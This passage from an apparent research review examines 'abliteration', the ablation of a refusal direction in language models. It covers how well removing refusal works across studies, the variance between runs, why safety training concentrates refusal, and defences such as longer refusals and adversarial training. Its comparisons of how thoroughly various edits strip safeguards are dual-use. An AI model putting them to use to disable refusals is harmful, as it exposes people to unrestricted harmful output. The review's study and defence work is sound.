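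The side effects were also larger. The researchers tested the four models on three hard reasoning benchmarks before and after ablating the chain-of-thought direction. Ten of the twelve scores fell, typically by 5–30% of their original value. If the edit had no effect and each score were equally likely to rise or fall, ten or more would fall about 2% of the time. The 2024 edit barely changed exam and mathematics scores, but the newer benchmarks are harder and depend on long chains of reasoning, which an edit has more chances to disrupt.

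Studies conflict on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. Reblitz-Richardson found that ablating a prompt direction turned only 4% of the model's refusals into coherent answers. Ablating a direction averaged over the chain of thought removed 88% of refusals, but only by making the text incoherent.

Incomplete text explains part of the conflict. When Yamaguchi and colleagues ablated the prompt direction on the 24 refused prompts, 39.9% of GPT-OSS-20B's outputs never finished. They scored these as 0, but the finished answers scored so high that a prompt's average could still pass 0.4. With the chain-of-thought direction, only 4.1% of outputs failed to finish, so incomplete text can't account for the whole difference. The two studies also used different requests and estimated their directions from different data. It is unclear how well a one-direction edit works on this model until someone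 runs both sets of requests under one scoring rule.

### Public use and missing failures

Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, hosted over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024, according to *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a May 2026 report by the US broadcaster NPR, published by WXXI News. A US research consortium cited in the report says they outnumber models whose safeguards were removed by other methods.

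The six thousand uploads are good evidence that the edit is easy and popular, and it would be odd for so many people to keep posting such models if the edit usually did nothing. But the count doesn't measure refusals before or after the edit. People choose the label themselves, one edited model can appear several times in different file formats, and some of the tenfold growth presumably reflects the growth of the site. Many uploads also start from the same few popular models, so they amount to far fewer than six thousand independent tests.

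The larger problem is that failures are less likely to be posted, because people have little reason to share an edit that fails or leaves a model producing nonsense. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people try the edit on 100 models and it works on 60. If they post 90% of the successes and 10% of the failures, the public sees 54 successes and 4 failures, so a true success rate of 60% looks like 93%.

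Research papers can have the same bias. The program in Young's 2025 comparison ran on all sixteen models, but the paper gives refusal counts for only eight, which it describes as representative and which don't include Gemma-2 9B. Nothing suggests that Young hid bad results, but the range of 2 to 54 remaining refusals might be wider if it included all sixteen. Young also notes in a 2026 paper that the evidence for several refinements of the edit is thin and comes mainly from blog posts.

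Researchers also have some incentive to report failures, because a failure to reproduce a famous result is itself worth publishing. Hadetskyi and colleagues prominently reported the models whose refusals the edit did not reduce, and Reblitz-Richardson, who preregistered the study, reported both the GPT-OSS-20B failure and the rise in OLMo's refusals. Unpublished failures probably inflate estimates of how often the edit works on a new model, but they can't explain the large drops on models where researchers measured refusals before and after the edit, using prompts that had not been used to choose the direction.

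### Refusal before and after the edit

The rates below are shares of test prompts. The prompts, scorers and versions of the edit differ between studies, so figures are more comparable within a row than across rows. For the reasoning models, the "after" column gives the rate for the chain-of-thought direction first, then the rate for the prompt direction.

| Model and test | Before | After | Scorer | Source |
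|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0.95 | 0.01 | Refusal phrases | Arditi and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.000 | 0.000 | Study's own refusal test | Reblitz-Richardson |
| OLMo-3 7B, weights edited | 0.575 | 0.000 | Study's own refusal test | Reblitz-Richardson |
| OLMo-3 7B, activations edited at one layer | 0.62 | 0.78 | Study's own refusal test | Reblitz-Richardson |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.900 | 0.475 | Study's own refusal test | Reblitz-Richardson |
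| Zephyr 7B | Not given | 0.02 | Refusal and warning phrases | Young |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Not given | 0.24 | Refusal and warning phrases | Young |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Not given | 0.42 | Refusal and warning phrases | Young |
| StableLM 2 12B | Not given | 0.54 | Refusal and warning phrases | Young |
| Kimi K2, study's cybersecurity prompts | 1.00 | 0.07 | Refusal phrases | Hadetskyi and colleagues |
| Kimi K2, benchmark cybercrime prompts | 0.88 | 0.51 | Refusal phrases | Hadetskyi and colleagues |
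| Qwen2.5 14B, Belarusian prompts, English direction | 0.76 | 0.01 | WildGuard, a trained classifier | Ivanova |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 0.387 | 0.004; 0.101 | Average compliance below 0.4 | Yamaguchi and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 0.298 | 0.039; 0.041 | Average compliance below 0.4 | Yamaguchi and colleagues |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.600 | 0.075; 0.085 | Average compliance below 0.4 | Yamaguchi and colleagues |
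| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.934 | 0.035; 0.070 | Average compliance below 0.4 | Yamaguchi and colleagues |

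## Why repeated runs agree, and when they do not

In the 2024 experiment, almost every step after the choice of model and prompts was deterministic, so a second run would have given nearly the same numbers. Later studies included more randomness, and their results vary much more.

### No training seed

Ablation needs only averages, subtractions and a fixed rule for choosing among candidates, so there is no training seed to vary.

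Arditi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on examples of harmful answers, which reduced its refusal score to 0.00. The score was 0.01 after ablation and also after subtracting a fixed amount of the refusal direction. All three interventions removed refusal about equally well in this model, so the size of the effect doesn't depend on ablation in particular. Only fine-tuning could give a different result with another training seed.

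The models still depend on a training seed, so the experiment can't show whether Llama-3, if trained again with a different seed, would lose its refusals as completely.

### Averaging over prompts

The choice of the 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts was random, but averaging removes most of its influence. Suppose the true harmful and harmless averages are a distance D apart, and a single prompt's activation typically lies a distance S from the average for its kind. With n prompts of each kind, the error in the estimated difference has a length of about √(2S²/n). In a space with thousands of dimensions, this error is usually almost perpendicular to the true direction, so the cosine similarity between the estimated and true directions is about

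c ≈ D / √(D² + 2S²/n)

If a later layer reads the refusal signal along the true direction, ablating the estimated one leaves a fraction 1 − c² of that signal in place. Take the invented case where S is twice D, so that individual prompts vary more than the two averages differ:

| Prompts of each kind | Cosine similarity to the true direction | Signal left after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 89% |
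| 32 | 0.89 | 20% |
| 128 | 0.97 | 6% |

Measurements on real models look much like the bottom row. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares a reference direction computed from almost 20,000 prompts with 100 directions from small random subsets. The average cosine similarity was 0.96 and the lowest was 0.90. By the formula above, these would leave 8% and 19% of the signal. *RAS* (2026), which proposes a safety measure based on the refusal direction, reports a similar test in a Llama model with five prompt sets. The ten pairs of directions had an average similarity of 0.94.

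Nguyen and colleagues found an exception when they repeatedly resampled prompts from the 2024 collection. The similarity stayed above 0.9 in Llama-3.1 8B and Gemma-2 9B, but fell to between 0.7 and 0.8 in the early and middle layers of Qwen3 8B after its safety training. At 0.75, ablation would leave 44% of the signal. A procedure that tests candidates from many layers can avoid the unstable ones, but a researcher who fixes the layer in advance might not.

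Averaging only removes differences due to chance, so a larger sample would not correct for a systematic choice of prompts, such as the matched topics in Hadetskyi and colleagues' comparison of 24 models.

### Selection and clear cases

Arditi and colleagues scored every candidate direction and applied the same selection rule each time. If an unlucky sample of prompts spoils the estimate at one layer, they can still pick a candidate from a neighbouring layer. Because every candidate is scored, two researchers with the same model and prompts will also choose the same direction.

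They also filtered the prompts, dropping harmful ones that the unedited model did not clearly tend to refuse and harmless ones that it did tend to refuse. According to their appendix, this filter applied to the validation and test sets, but the main test seems to have kept all 100 JailbreakBench instructions. Such a filter should make results steadier, since Larsen found that within each of four models, prompts that drew more compliance also got less consistent responses.

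The selection scores give a rough idea of how far the edited models were from refusing. The researchers measured the log-odds of a reply opening with a typical refusal token:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A value of 0 means even odds, and each increase of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7. After ablation, the average on the harmful validation prompts ranged from −4.2 in Qwen 72B to −14.4 in Gemma 2B. For a prompt at the average, the probability is about 1.4% in Qwen 72B and less than one in a million in Gemma 2B. Llama-3 8B averaged −9.7, or about 0.006%. These averages are somewhat optimistic because the same prompts were used to choose the direction, but they suggest that most edited models were far from even odds.

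Activation addition, which adds the direction to harmless prompts, gave an average refusal log-odds of 7.7 in Llama-3 8B but only 0.13, or a 53% chance of a refusal opening, in Llama-3 70B. The 70B average might combine prompts the model would almost certainly refuse with others it would almost certainly answer. But if many prompts were close to even odds, small changes could easily alter which harmless requests the model refuses.

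### Greedy decoding is almost repeatable

Greedy decoding removes the deliberate randomness from text generation, so in theory it always gives the same answer, but rounding in the computer's arithmetic sometimes changes the result.

When every step of a sum is rounded, the order of the additions can change the result. With three significant figures, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 disappears in the rounding, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains how this affects language models. Software usually processes several prompts together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds numbers. The differences are tiny, but when the two most probable tokens are nearly tied, they can change which one the model outputs, and every later token then depends on the changed text.

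*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports running one prompt greedily through Qwen3 8B in five batch settings. Four gave identical text, but in the other, a batch of eight copies, the text diverged at the 58th token. A single prompt can't show how often this happens. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports a broader test across 12 combinations of graphics processor, number of processors and batch size. Greedy results differed between the combinations at the 16-bit precisions tested, but the variation almost vanished with 32-bit arithmetic.

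Rounding probably has less effect on whether a model refuses than on the wording of a long answer. A model usually begins a refusal within its first few words, and in most of the edited models the log-odds of refusal at that point were far from zero. A small change at the 58th token would more often alter the wording of an answer than turn it into a refusal.

### The arithmetic of a rate near zero

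Part of the steadiness has nothing to do with language models. Suppose a model refuses each prompt with probability p, and a scorer records 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The average score is p. A score of 1 differs from it by 1 − p and occurs with probability p, while a score of 0 differs from it by p and occurs with probability 1 − p. The variance of one score is therefore

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

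Averaging over n independent prompts divides the variance by n, and taking the square root gives the standard error:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

| Refusal rate | Standard error with 100 prompts (points) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 |
| 20% | 4.0 |
| 5% or 95% | 2.2 |
| 2% | 1.4 |
| 1% | 1.0 |

An edit that leaves 2% of refusals will look more than three times as steady as one that leaves 50%, even if the underlying process is no more reliable. In the 2024 experiment, this makes the results look steadier both before and after the edit, since refusals in Llama-3 8B started at 95% and ended at 1%.

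The standard error formula fails when the measured refusal rate is zero, because it gives a standard error of 0. A model with a true refusal rate of 3% would refuse none of 100 prompts about 5% of the time, so a model with a reported rate of 0.000 on a small test set may still refuse occasionally.

Arditi and colleagues calculated the error bars in their main charts with this formula, so the bars don't include the variation that would come from estimating the direction again, sampling the replies or retraining the model.

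Those other kinds of variation also shrink when the refusal rate is near zero, at least in percentage points. Suppose repeating an experiment shifts the log-odds of refusal by 0.8. This would raise a refusal rate of 50% to 69%, a change of 19 points, but would raise a rate of 2% only to 4.3%, a change of just over 2 points.

The low variance of the 2024 result follows from its large size. When an edit removes almost all refusals in every model, the remaining refusal rates are all close to zero, so they can't differ much between models or runs. This limit on variation doesn't explain why ablation brought the refusal rate so close to zero.

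### Sampled replies

Most people use chat models with sampled rather than greedy decoding. Larsen's 20 configurations combined four temperatures with five random seeds, so the results also show how much sampling matters at each temperature. The table gives the share of the 876 prompts whose five replies at a given temperature did not all get the same label.

| Model | Greedy decoding (temperature 0) | Temperature 1 |
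|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% |

For Qwen2.5 7B, at least 9 of the 81 prompts that changed under greedy decoding did so only because the judge was inconsistent.

In Llama 3.1 8B, a single greedy reply got the same label as a larger set of replies 98.7% of the time, but agreement fell to 90.3% at temperature 1. Sampling matters less for an average over many prompts, because changes in opposite directions partly cancel. Suppose a model always refuses 80 of 100 prompts and refuses the other 20 half the time. Those 20 results are unpredictable, but the overall refusal rate stays near 90% across runs, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points.

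Sampling can also shift the average. In Larsen's test, full compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%, perhaps because the replies were less coherent. Earlier work by Huang and colleagues, which Young cites in the 2026 study of newer releases, found that decoding settings can change refusal rates substantially. The direction of the shift seems to depend on the model and the settings.

Larsen tested only unedited models, and there seems to be no published test of the same kind on ablated ones. The selection scores allow a guess, because at temperature 1 a model samples directly from its probabilities. For an average validation prompt, the edited Qwen 72B should open about 1.4% of its replies with a typical refusal token, and the edited Llama-3 8B far fewer, so sampling would add few refusals. This guess could be wrong if the edited model is nearly undecided on some prompts despite the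 low average, or if it often refuses later in its reply or in unusual words.

Sampling might make the effect smaller by lowering the refusal rate before ablation. If an unedited model sometimes complies when its replies are sampled, ablation has less refusal to remove.

### Different system prompts

Runs with the same weights, test prompts and decoding can still disagree if the system prompt changes. Default system prompts made a large difference to the edited Llama-2 models but not to the edited Qwen models.

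The safety instructions in Llama-2's prompt turned out not to be the whole explanation. When Arditi and colleagues gave Llama-2's system prompt to the edited Qwen models, attack success fell only from 79.2% to 75.5% in the 7B model and from 84.3% to 78.0% in the 14B model. They then tested 12 system prompt conditions, most of them with some instruction about safety or ethics:

| Edited model | Mean attack success | Standard deviation across conditions (points) |
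|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 30.0% | 23.3 |
| Qwen 7B | 76.7% | 5.9 |

Llama-2 seems to respond more strongly to system prompts in general. Two teams testing the same edited Llama-2 weights could report very different effects if they used different system prompts, even though each would get almost the same number every time it repeated its own test.

### A randomised search

In Young's November 2026 study, the choice of edit itself involved chance. Young compared an older and a newer release in each of five pairs to test whether newer models are harder to edit. For each model and method, a program tried 100 versions of the edit, chosen partly at random. It kept the version with the fewest refusals on 100 development prompts, subject to a limit on how far the edited model's predictions could drift from the original's on harmless prompts. Young then tested that version on 972 other harmful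 prompts.

The table gives each model's refusal rate before the edit, after an edit based on plain difference-in-means, and after an edit using the method that worked best on that model in the first run.

| Model | Before | Difference-in-means | Lowest of all methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 76.8% | 47.4% | 3.9% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 89.9% | 74.3% | 14.0% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 88.3% | 73.8% | 26.6% |
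| Gemma-4 31B | 89.3% | 90.1% | 0.6% |
| OLMo-2 32B | 83.2% | 33.5% | 3.6% |
| Olmo-3.1 32B | 84.1% | 68.3% | 10.8% |
| Mistral Small (2024) | 55.7% | 32.8% | 3.7% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 73.6% | 28.5% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.1% | 20.6% | 4.7% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 88.5% | 54.6% | 18.0% |

Difference-in-means left between 20.6% and 90.1% of prompts refused, with an average of 52%. It lowered the refusal rate by about 28 points on average and failed completely in Gemma-4 31B. These effects are much weaker than the near-total loss of refusals in 2024. The refusal rates also lie mostly in the middle of the scale, where the limits at 0% and 100% do little to mask variation.

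For the two small models at the bottom of the table, Young repeated the whole search with a second random seed. The refusal rate changed significantly in all ten combinations of model and method, by a median of 9.4 points and a maximum of 25.2. The choice of test prompts can't explain these changes, because both runs used the same 972 prompts. Even a new sample of that size would have a standard error of at most 1.6 points.

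Young estimated a standard deviation between runs of 9.2 points from these pairs. In three of the ten pairs, the second run also used a different batch size because the computer had run out of memory at the first setting. Without those three pairs, the estimate is 7.2 points, which is still large.

Variation of this size can change a conclusion. With one method, the newer small model kept 14.2 points more refusals than the older one under the first seed and 0.0 points more under the second. If a single run has a standard deviation of 9.2 points, two models edited once each would have to differ by about 26 points for the gap to exceed twice its own standard deviation. Only 5 of the 16 comparisons between the larger models showed a gap that large.

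Despite the variation between seeds, the choice of method accounted for 94% of the variance among the ten results for Qwen2.5 7B and 88% for Qwen3.5 4B. A second run would change the individual refusal rates but would probably preserve a large difference between two methods.

Most of the variation came from the search, not from running the edited models. Young retested 46 saved models on the 100 development prompts, and 37 of them gave a refusal count within two of the original. Repeating the search with another seed changed the count by a median of 8 and by as many as 35. The directions came from the same prompts in both runs, so the count changed because the program found a different edit, not because the estimates had become less precise.

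### How much Young's result counts against the original

Young arguably tested a different procedure. The 2024 researchers scored every candidate and removed the chosen direction completely at every layer, whereas Young's program sampled from a much larger set of possible edits and might stop before finding a good one. Running a second seed therefore tests the reliability of Young's search, which depends on chance in a way the original procedure does not.

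The drift limit can explain only part of Young's higher refusal rates. It did matter in 15 of the 24 direction-based searches on the larger models, where the program found an edit that produced fewer refusals but exceeded the limit. But the 2024 selection rule had nearly the same limit on harmless prompts, and all thirteen models had a direction that met it. The newer models, the test prompts or the form of the edit may also have raised Young's rates.

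The form of the edit is a likely cause in the Gemma and OLMo models. These models rescale each layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, so part of a direction that the edit removes from the weights can reappear in the stream. The original Llama and Qwen models lack this step.

The one method of Young's five that did not use a refusal direction can't explain the seed result, because eight of the ten repeated combinations were direction-based. The largest change on the development prompts came from plain difference-in-means in Qwen2.5 7B, where one run left 55 refusals and the other left 20. Reblitz-Richardson's replication, which also used difference-in-means, removed every refusal from the same model. The two studies used different test prompts and scorers, but the gap suggests that the procedure matters at least as much as the model.

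Some public releases refuse fewer prompts than Young's best versions of the same models. A public edit of Qwen3.8 27B refused 1.4% of the 972 prompts, compared with 14.0% for Young's best version, and one of Olmo-3.1 32B refused 0.7%, compared with 10.8%. Both edits' average scores on capability tests stayed within a point of the original models' scores. Of the eight public models that Young tested, four refused less than Young's best version and two refused more. But people tend to upload the edits that worked, so these results are weak evidence of how often a new attempt would succeed.

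"Near-deterministic" fairly describes a fixed edit to a fixed model, tested under fixed conditions. It probably also applies when researchers repeat the 2024 procedure with new prompts of the same kind, because the estimated directions agree so closely. It is too strong for the general claim that removing a refusal direction reliably removes refusal, since the result can change greatly with the search, the system prompt or the form of the edit. The 2024 paper gives one result per model. A direct test would run its whole procedure many times on one model, with new prompts and sampled replies each time, and report the spread in refusal rates.

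## How safety training concentrates refusal in one direction

Ablation gives steady results partly because its effect is so large. The effect may be large because safety training teaches the model one shared response to many different harmful requests, and the model settles on that response at the very start of its answer. Refusal could then depend on a single direction rather than on many of the residual stream's thousands of dimensions, even though the requests differ widely.

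### The first few words of an answer

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens a model writes. On 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2 7B Chat opened 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and a Gemma 7B chat model opened 96.7% with "I am unable".

Researchers tested how much refusal openings matter by fixing the first words of each answer from base models, which have had no safety training. With no fixed opening, base Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time and base Gemma 7B did so 85.4% of the time. Starting each answer with "I apologize" lowered both rates to about 14%, and "I apologize, but I cannot" lowered them to 2.1% and 1.0%. Base models have already learned from ordinary writing that text beginning with such a phrase rarely goes on to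 give the requested instructions. Safety training could therefore make a model look safe by changing little more than the probability of a few opening phrases.

Safety training seems to change mainly the first few tokens of a chat model's answer. Qi and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities of chat models and their base models at each position in a set of harmful answers. The probabilities differed much more at the first few tokens than later on. When they supplied the start of a harmful answer, the chat models' rate of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50% as the supplied text got longer.

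Both main kinds of safety training encourage the model to refuse at the start of an answer. In supervised fine-tuning, the example refusals begin at the first word, because people don't naturally write answers that start helping with a crime and then decline. In reinforcement learning, the reward depends on answers the model writes itself. Once nearly all of those open with a refusal, the model almost never gets far into a harmful answer, so training rarely penalises it for continuing one.

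If the opening largely determines the rest of the answer, an edit that changes the opening will greatly affect the whole answer. But these experiments changed the text rather than the activations. Ablation acts at every token, so it may also weaken refusal later in an answer.

Safety training doesn't have to concentrate its effect on the first few tokens of an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard preference optimisation with a version that presents the training examples in stages. In three models, the staged version suppressed the tokens of unsafe answers about three times as strongly in total. Between tokens 20 and 100, average suppression was 9.0 on the study's scale, compared with 3.3 for the standard version. This made the models harder to mislead with a fixed opening, but it doesn't show that ablation would work less well on them.

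### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, present evidence that the refusal direction does not also hold everything the model knows about harm. If it did, removing refusal with one direction would be harder. They studied Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen2 7B at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the chat template before the reply.

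At the end of the request, activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, even when the model answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one. At the end of the template tokens that follow the request, they grouped mainly by whether the model would refuse. These tokens also contribute to refusal. Without them, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 96.0% to 58.9% in Llama-3, from 98.0% to 81.3% in Qwen2 and from 100% to 85.3% in Llama-2.

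Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction at the end of the template. In Llama-2, the cosine similarity between the two averaged only about 0.1. Adding either one to harmless requests could cause refusals, so they needed a test in which the two would have different effects.

After each request, researchers added a question asking whether the request could cause harm. The model had to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it could not. For a harmless request, adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the reply from "No" to "Certainly", as if the request were harmful. Adding the refusal direction generally left the reply at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the reply to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

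This suggests that a model can lose its tendency to refuse and still recognise harm. Similarly, when Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests, the models began to comply, but the harmfulness signal hardly changed. They also found that refusal directions for different risk categories were more alike than the corresponding harmfulness directions. One refusal direction could therefore cover both fraud and harassment, even though the model represents the two harms differently.

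The two positions may differ less sharply in what they encode than this account suggests. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that when researchers insert the template tokens that introduce a reply into a half-written answer, those tokens signal harm much more clearly than the answer's own tokens. So the template tokens, where the 2024 team looked for its refusal directions, seem to carry information about harm as well as refusal.

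If harmful requests of many kinds lead to one decision, different jailbreaks should interfere with the same signal. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested this in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024), using four jailbreak methods on Llama-3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. All four methods shifted activations away from the refusal direction. When the researchers reset the component along that direction to its usual level for harmful requests, the jailbreaks largely stopped working. This evidence is much broader than the 2024 team's test of a single suffix on its smallest model. But Zhao and colleagues report that jailbreaks based on persuasion sometimes weaken the harmfulness signal too.

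### How repeated openings could produce one direction

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, offers a mathematical account of how stock openings could concentrate refusal in the activations. It starts from the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change would increase the training error fastest. Training moves roughly the opposite way. For the first token of a refusal, the gradient at the final layer is

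g = Σₖ pₖwₖ − w_r

Here wₖ is the vector the model uses to score token k, pₖ is the probability it gives that token, and r is the first token of the target refusal. If every refusal in the training data starts with "I", the gradient for every harmful prompt contains the same term, −w_I, so prompts about fraud and prompts about malware push the final activation in much the same direction. The pushes differ more when refusals start with different tokens.

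Labunets measures this concentration with stable rank. For a set of vectors stacked as the rows of a matrix M, it is

sr(M) = (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …) / σ₁²

The singular values σ measure how strongly the vectors extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions, ordered from strongest to weakest. If all the vectors lie along one direction, every value after the first is zero and the stable rank is 1.

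The first tokens of a set of refusals can be represented as a matrix in which each refusal is a row, with a 1 in the column for its first token and 0 everywhere else. The squared singular values of this matrix are the number of times each token occurs. If seven of ten refusals begin with "I" and the other three each begin with a different token, the stable rank is (7 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 7, or about 1.4. In general, the stable rank is 1 divided by the share of the most common token.

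| First tokens in the training refusals | Share of the commonest | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|
| One token | 100% | 1 |
| Four tokens, split 70/10/10/10 | 70% | 1.4 |
| Four tokens, equally common | 25% | 4 |
| Sixteen tokens, equally common | 6.25% | 16 |

Adding a few rare alternatives to a stock phrase therefore makes little difference.

These numbers describe the training targets, and the activations may behave differently. The model's own predictions also enter the gradient, and the gradient has to pass back through many layers. In an idealised case, each layer multiplies all the gradients by the same matrix B, and Labunets proves that

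sr(A) / κ² ≤ sr(AB) ≤ κ² sr(A)

where A contains the gradients before the multiplication and κ is the ratio between the most and the least that B stretches any vector. If B stretches everything equally, κ is 1 and the stable rank doesn't change. If κ is 3, the stable rank could rise or fall by a factor of nine, so the bound says little. Real transformers also apply a different matrix for each prompt. The theory gives a reason to expect a link between varied openings and varied activations, but only experiments can establish how strong it is.

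### Tests on a model with one billion parameters

Labunets tested the theory on OLMo-2 1B, for which Ai2 has released versions from several stages of training. In the first comparison, which used 60 harmful prompts, the base model refused few, and ablation changed little. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused nearly all of them, and ablation removed some of those refusals. Ablation removed considerably more after the later stages, which used preference optimisation and reinforcement learning.

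A usable refusal direction was present after the first stage of chat training. The directions from that stage and the later ones were very similar, as were their stable ranks, so stable rank can't explain why ablation worked better after the later stages. The stages also differed in data, objective and length, so this comparison can't isolate what strengthened the effect.

To link the refusal direction more closely to training, Labunets took single, tiny training steps on the first token of an answer and recorded how the activations moved. Steps towards refusals moved them along the refusal direction, while steps towards harmful answers or random English words moved them the opposite way. The effect was clearest in a middle layer. Across 60 prompts, the stable rank of these movements was only about 1 to 3, close to that of the differences between harmful prompts and the average harmless one.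 The main axis of movement only partly matched the refusal direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.56.

Two further tests left the model's weights unchanged. In one, Labunets paired the same 80 harmful prompts with refusals drawn from 1 to 16 different openings. The stable rank of the gradients generally rose with the number of openings, and it was about 2.3 times as high in a middle layer as in the last one. In the other, Labunets selected sets of 80 prompts, some with more varied refusal openings in the dataset than others. Where the activations had a higher stable rank, ablation caused a smaller rise in harmful answers and a slightly smaller drop in refusals. Because the sets contained different prompts, their topics may also have affected the result.

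The fine-tuning test avoids this problem by using the same prompts throughout. Labunets trained separate copies of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, with refusals that used 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 openings that were equally common. Labunets tested each copy when it first refused at least 60% of the questions. Copies trained with more openings had activations with a higher stable rank, and ablation removed fewer of their refusals. Over all of training, ablation lowered the refusal rate by at most 0.55 with 8 openings and 0.375 with 16.

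This is the best evidence for the theory, because Labunets set the variety of openings directly and used questions unrelated to harm. The difference is still uncertain. If both figures come from the same 40 questions, they correspond to 22 and 15 lost refusals, a gap of only about 1.6 standard errors when treated as two independent samples. Each setting also seems to have had only one training run. Even with 16 openings, ablation removed many refusals, and Labunets doubts that varied wording would be a complete defence.

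All of this evidence comes from one small model and English prompts. Labunets estimated each direction from the same prompts used to test it, which favours ablation. The theory covers only the first token and supervised fine-tuning, whereas seven of the thirteen models in the 2024 experiment were trained with preference optimisation. The theory is a plausible partial explanation of the 2024 results, but nobody has shown that varied openings would have the same effect in a model with 70 billion parameters.

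### How later layers use the signal

A concentrated direction would have little effect if later layers did not use it. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) traced the effects of adding the refusal direction to a model's activations or subtracting it. They used Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B, and treated each model as a network of connections between its attention and MLP components.

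One study compared runs with and without steering, then held most connections at their unsteered values and let only a subset respond to the steering. Between 8% and 11% of the connections were enough to reproduce 85% of the effect on next-token scores, while the remaining connections had almost no effect on their own. This part of the study used only prompts on which steering had succeeded, so the results describe only successful steering.

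Attention determines how much each token draws on each earlier token and what information passes between them. Fixing the first at its normal values weakened steering by only 8.83% on average, while fixing the second weakened it by 64%. The refusal direction therefore acts mainly by changing the information that attention passes along. It also acts through the MLPs, since removing its direct effect on them weakened steering by about 45%.

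In the two smaller models, Cheng and colleagues also used two training methods to find directions that steer refusal. The cosine similarities between these and the difference-in-means direction were only 0.10 to 0.42, but all of them worked through largely the same connections, with roughly 90% or more overlap. Since quite different directions can evidently act through the same process, subtracting averages doesn't have to find one exact vector, which helps explain why such a simple method is good enough.

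The study covers only refusal, so it can't show whether 10% of connections is unusually few. It also used addition and subtraction, whereas the main 2024 edit was ablation.

### Training longer refusals

If ablation is effective because models give stock refusals, training them to refuse differently should make it less effective. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models on 4,289 harmful prompts with longer refusals, along with 5,711 ordinary instructions. Each refusal opened with a neutral overview of the topic instead of a stock phrase, then declined and explained why. The researchers estimated a new refusal direction for each fine-tuned model, then ablated that direction.

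| Model | Refusals after ablation, original model | Refusals after ablation, longer refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 20.7% | 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 15.1% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 13.6% | 96.7% |

All three fine-tuned models refused every prompt before ablation, and ablation lowered their refusal rates by at most 9.1 percentage points, compared with about 78 to 80 points in the original models.

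Abu Shairah and colleagues attribute this to the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts. Ablation reduced that distance by 38% in the original Qwen2.5 1.5B and by 13% in the fine-tuned version. In Llama-2, however, the reductions were 26% and 18%. That gap is small compared with the difference in refusals, so distance alone evidently doesn't determine whether a model refuses.

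Some of the apparent protection may also come from damage to the model. After ablation, 89.1% of the fine-tuned Llama-2's responses were coherent, compared with 100% for the original, and its MMLU score fell from 46.4% to 41.8%. The judge labelled responses as safe or unsafe, so it could count a garbled response as a refusal. But in Qwen2.5 3B, 98.7% of responses stayed coherent and MMLU fell by only half a point, so damage can't explain the whole result.

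### Training under ablation

Yu and colleagues trained models to refuse even with the refusal direction removed. Their method repeatedly estimates the direction during training, removes it while the model processes some of the harmful prompts, and rewards the model for refusing anyway. As a control, they trained the same models on the same data without removing the direction. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model answered under ablation, averaged over three judges.

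| Model | Original | Ordinary refusal training | Training under ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 53.3% | 50.8% | 10.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.6% | 70.0% | 21.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 92.8% | 44.2% | 18.8% |

The control matters because any extra refusal training might help. Extra training accounts for only 6% of the improvement in Llama-3 and 24% in Mistral, but 66% in Gemma. Abu Shairah and colleagues compared their models only with the originals, so some of their improvement may also come from the extra training.

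Under ablation, the retrained Llama-3 still tended to open in a friendly, compliant tone, but then declined or explained why the request was harmful. This fits the early-token account well, because ablation still changed the opening but the rest of the answer no longer followed from it.

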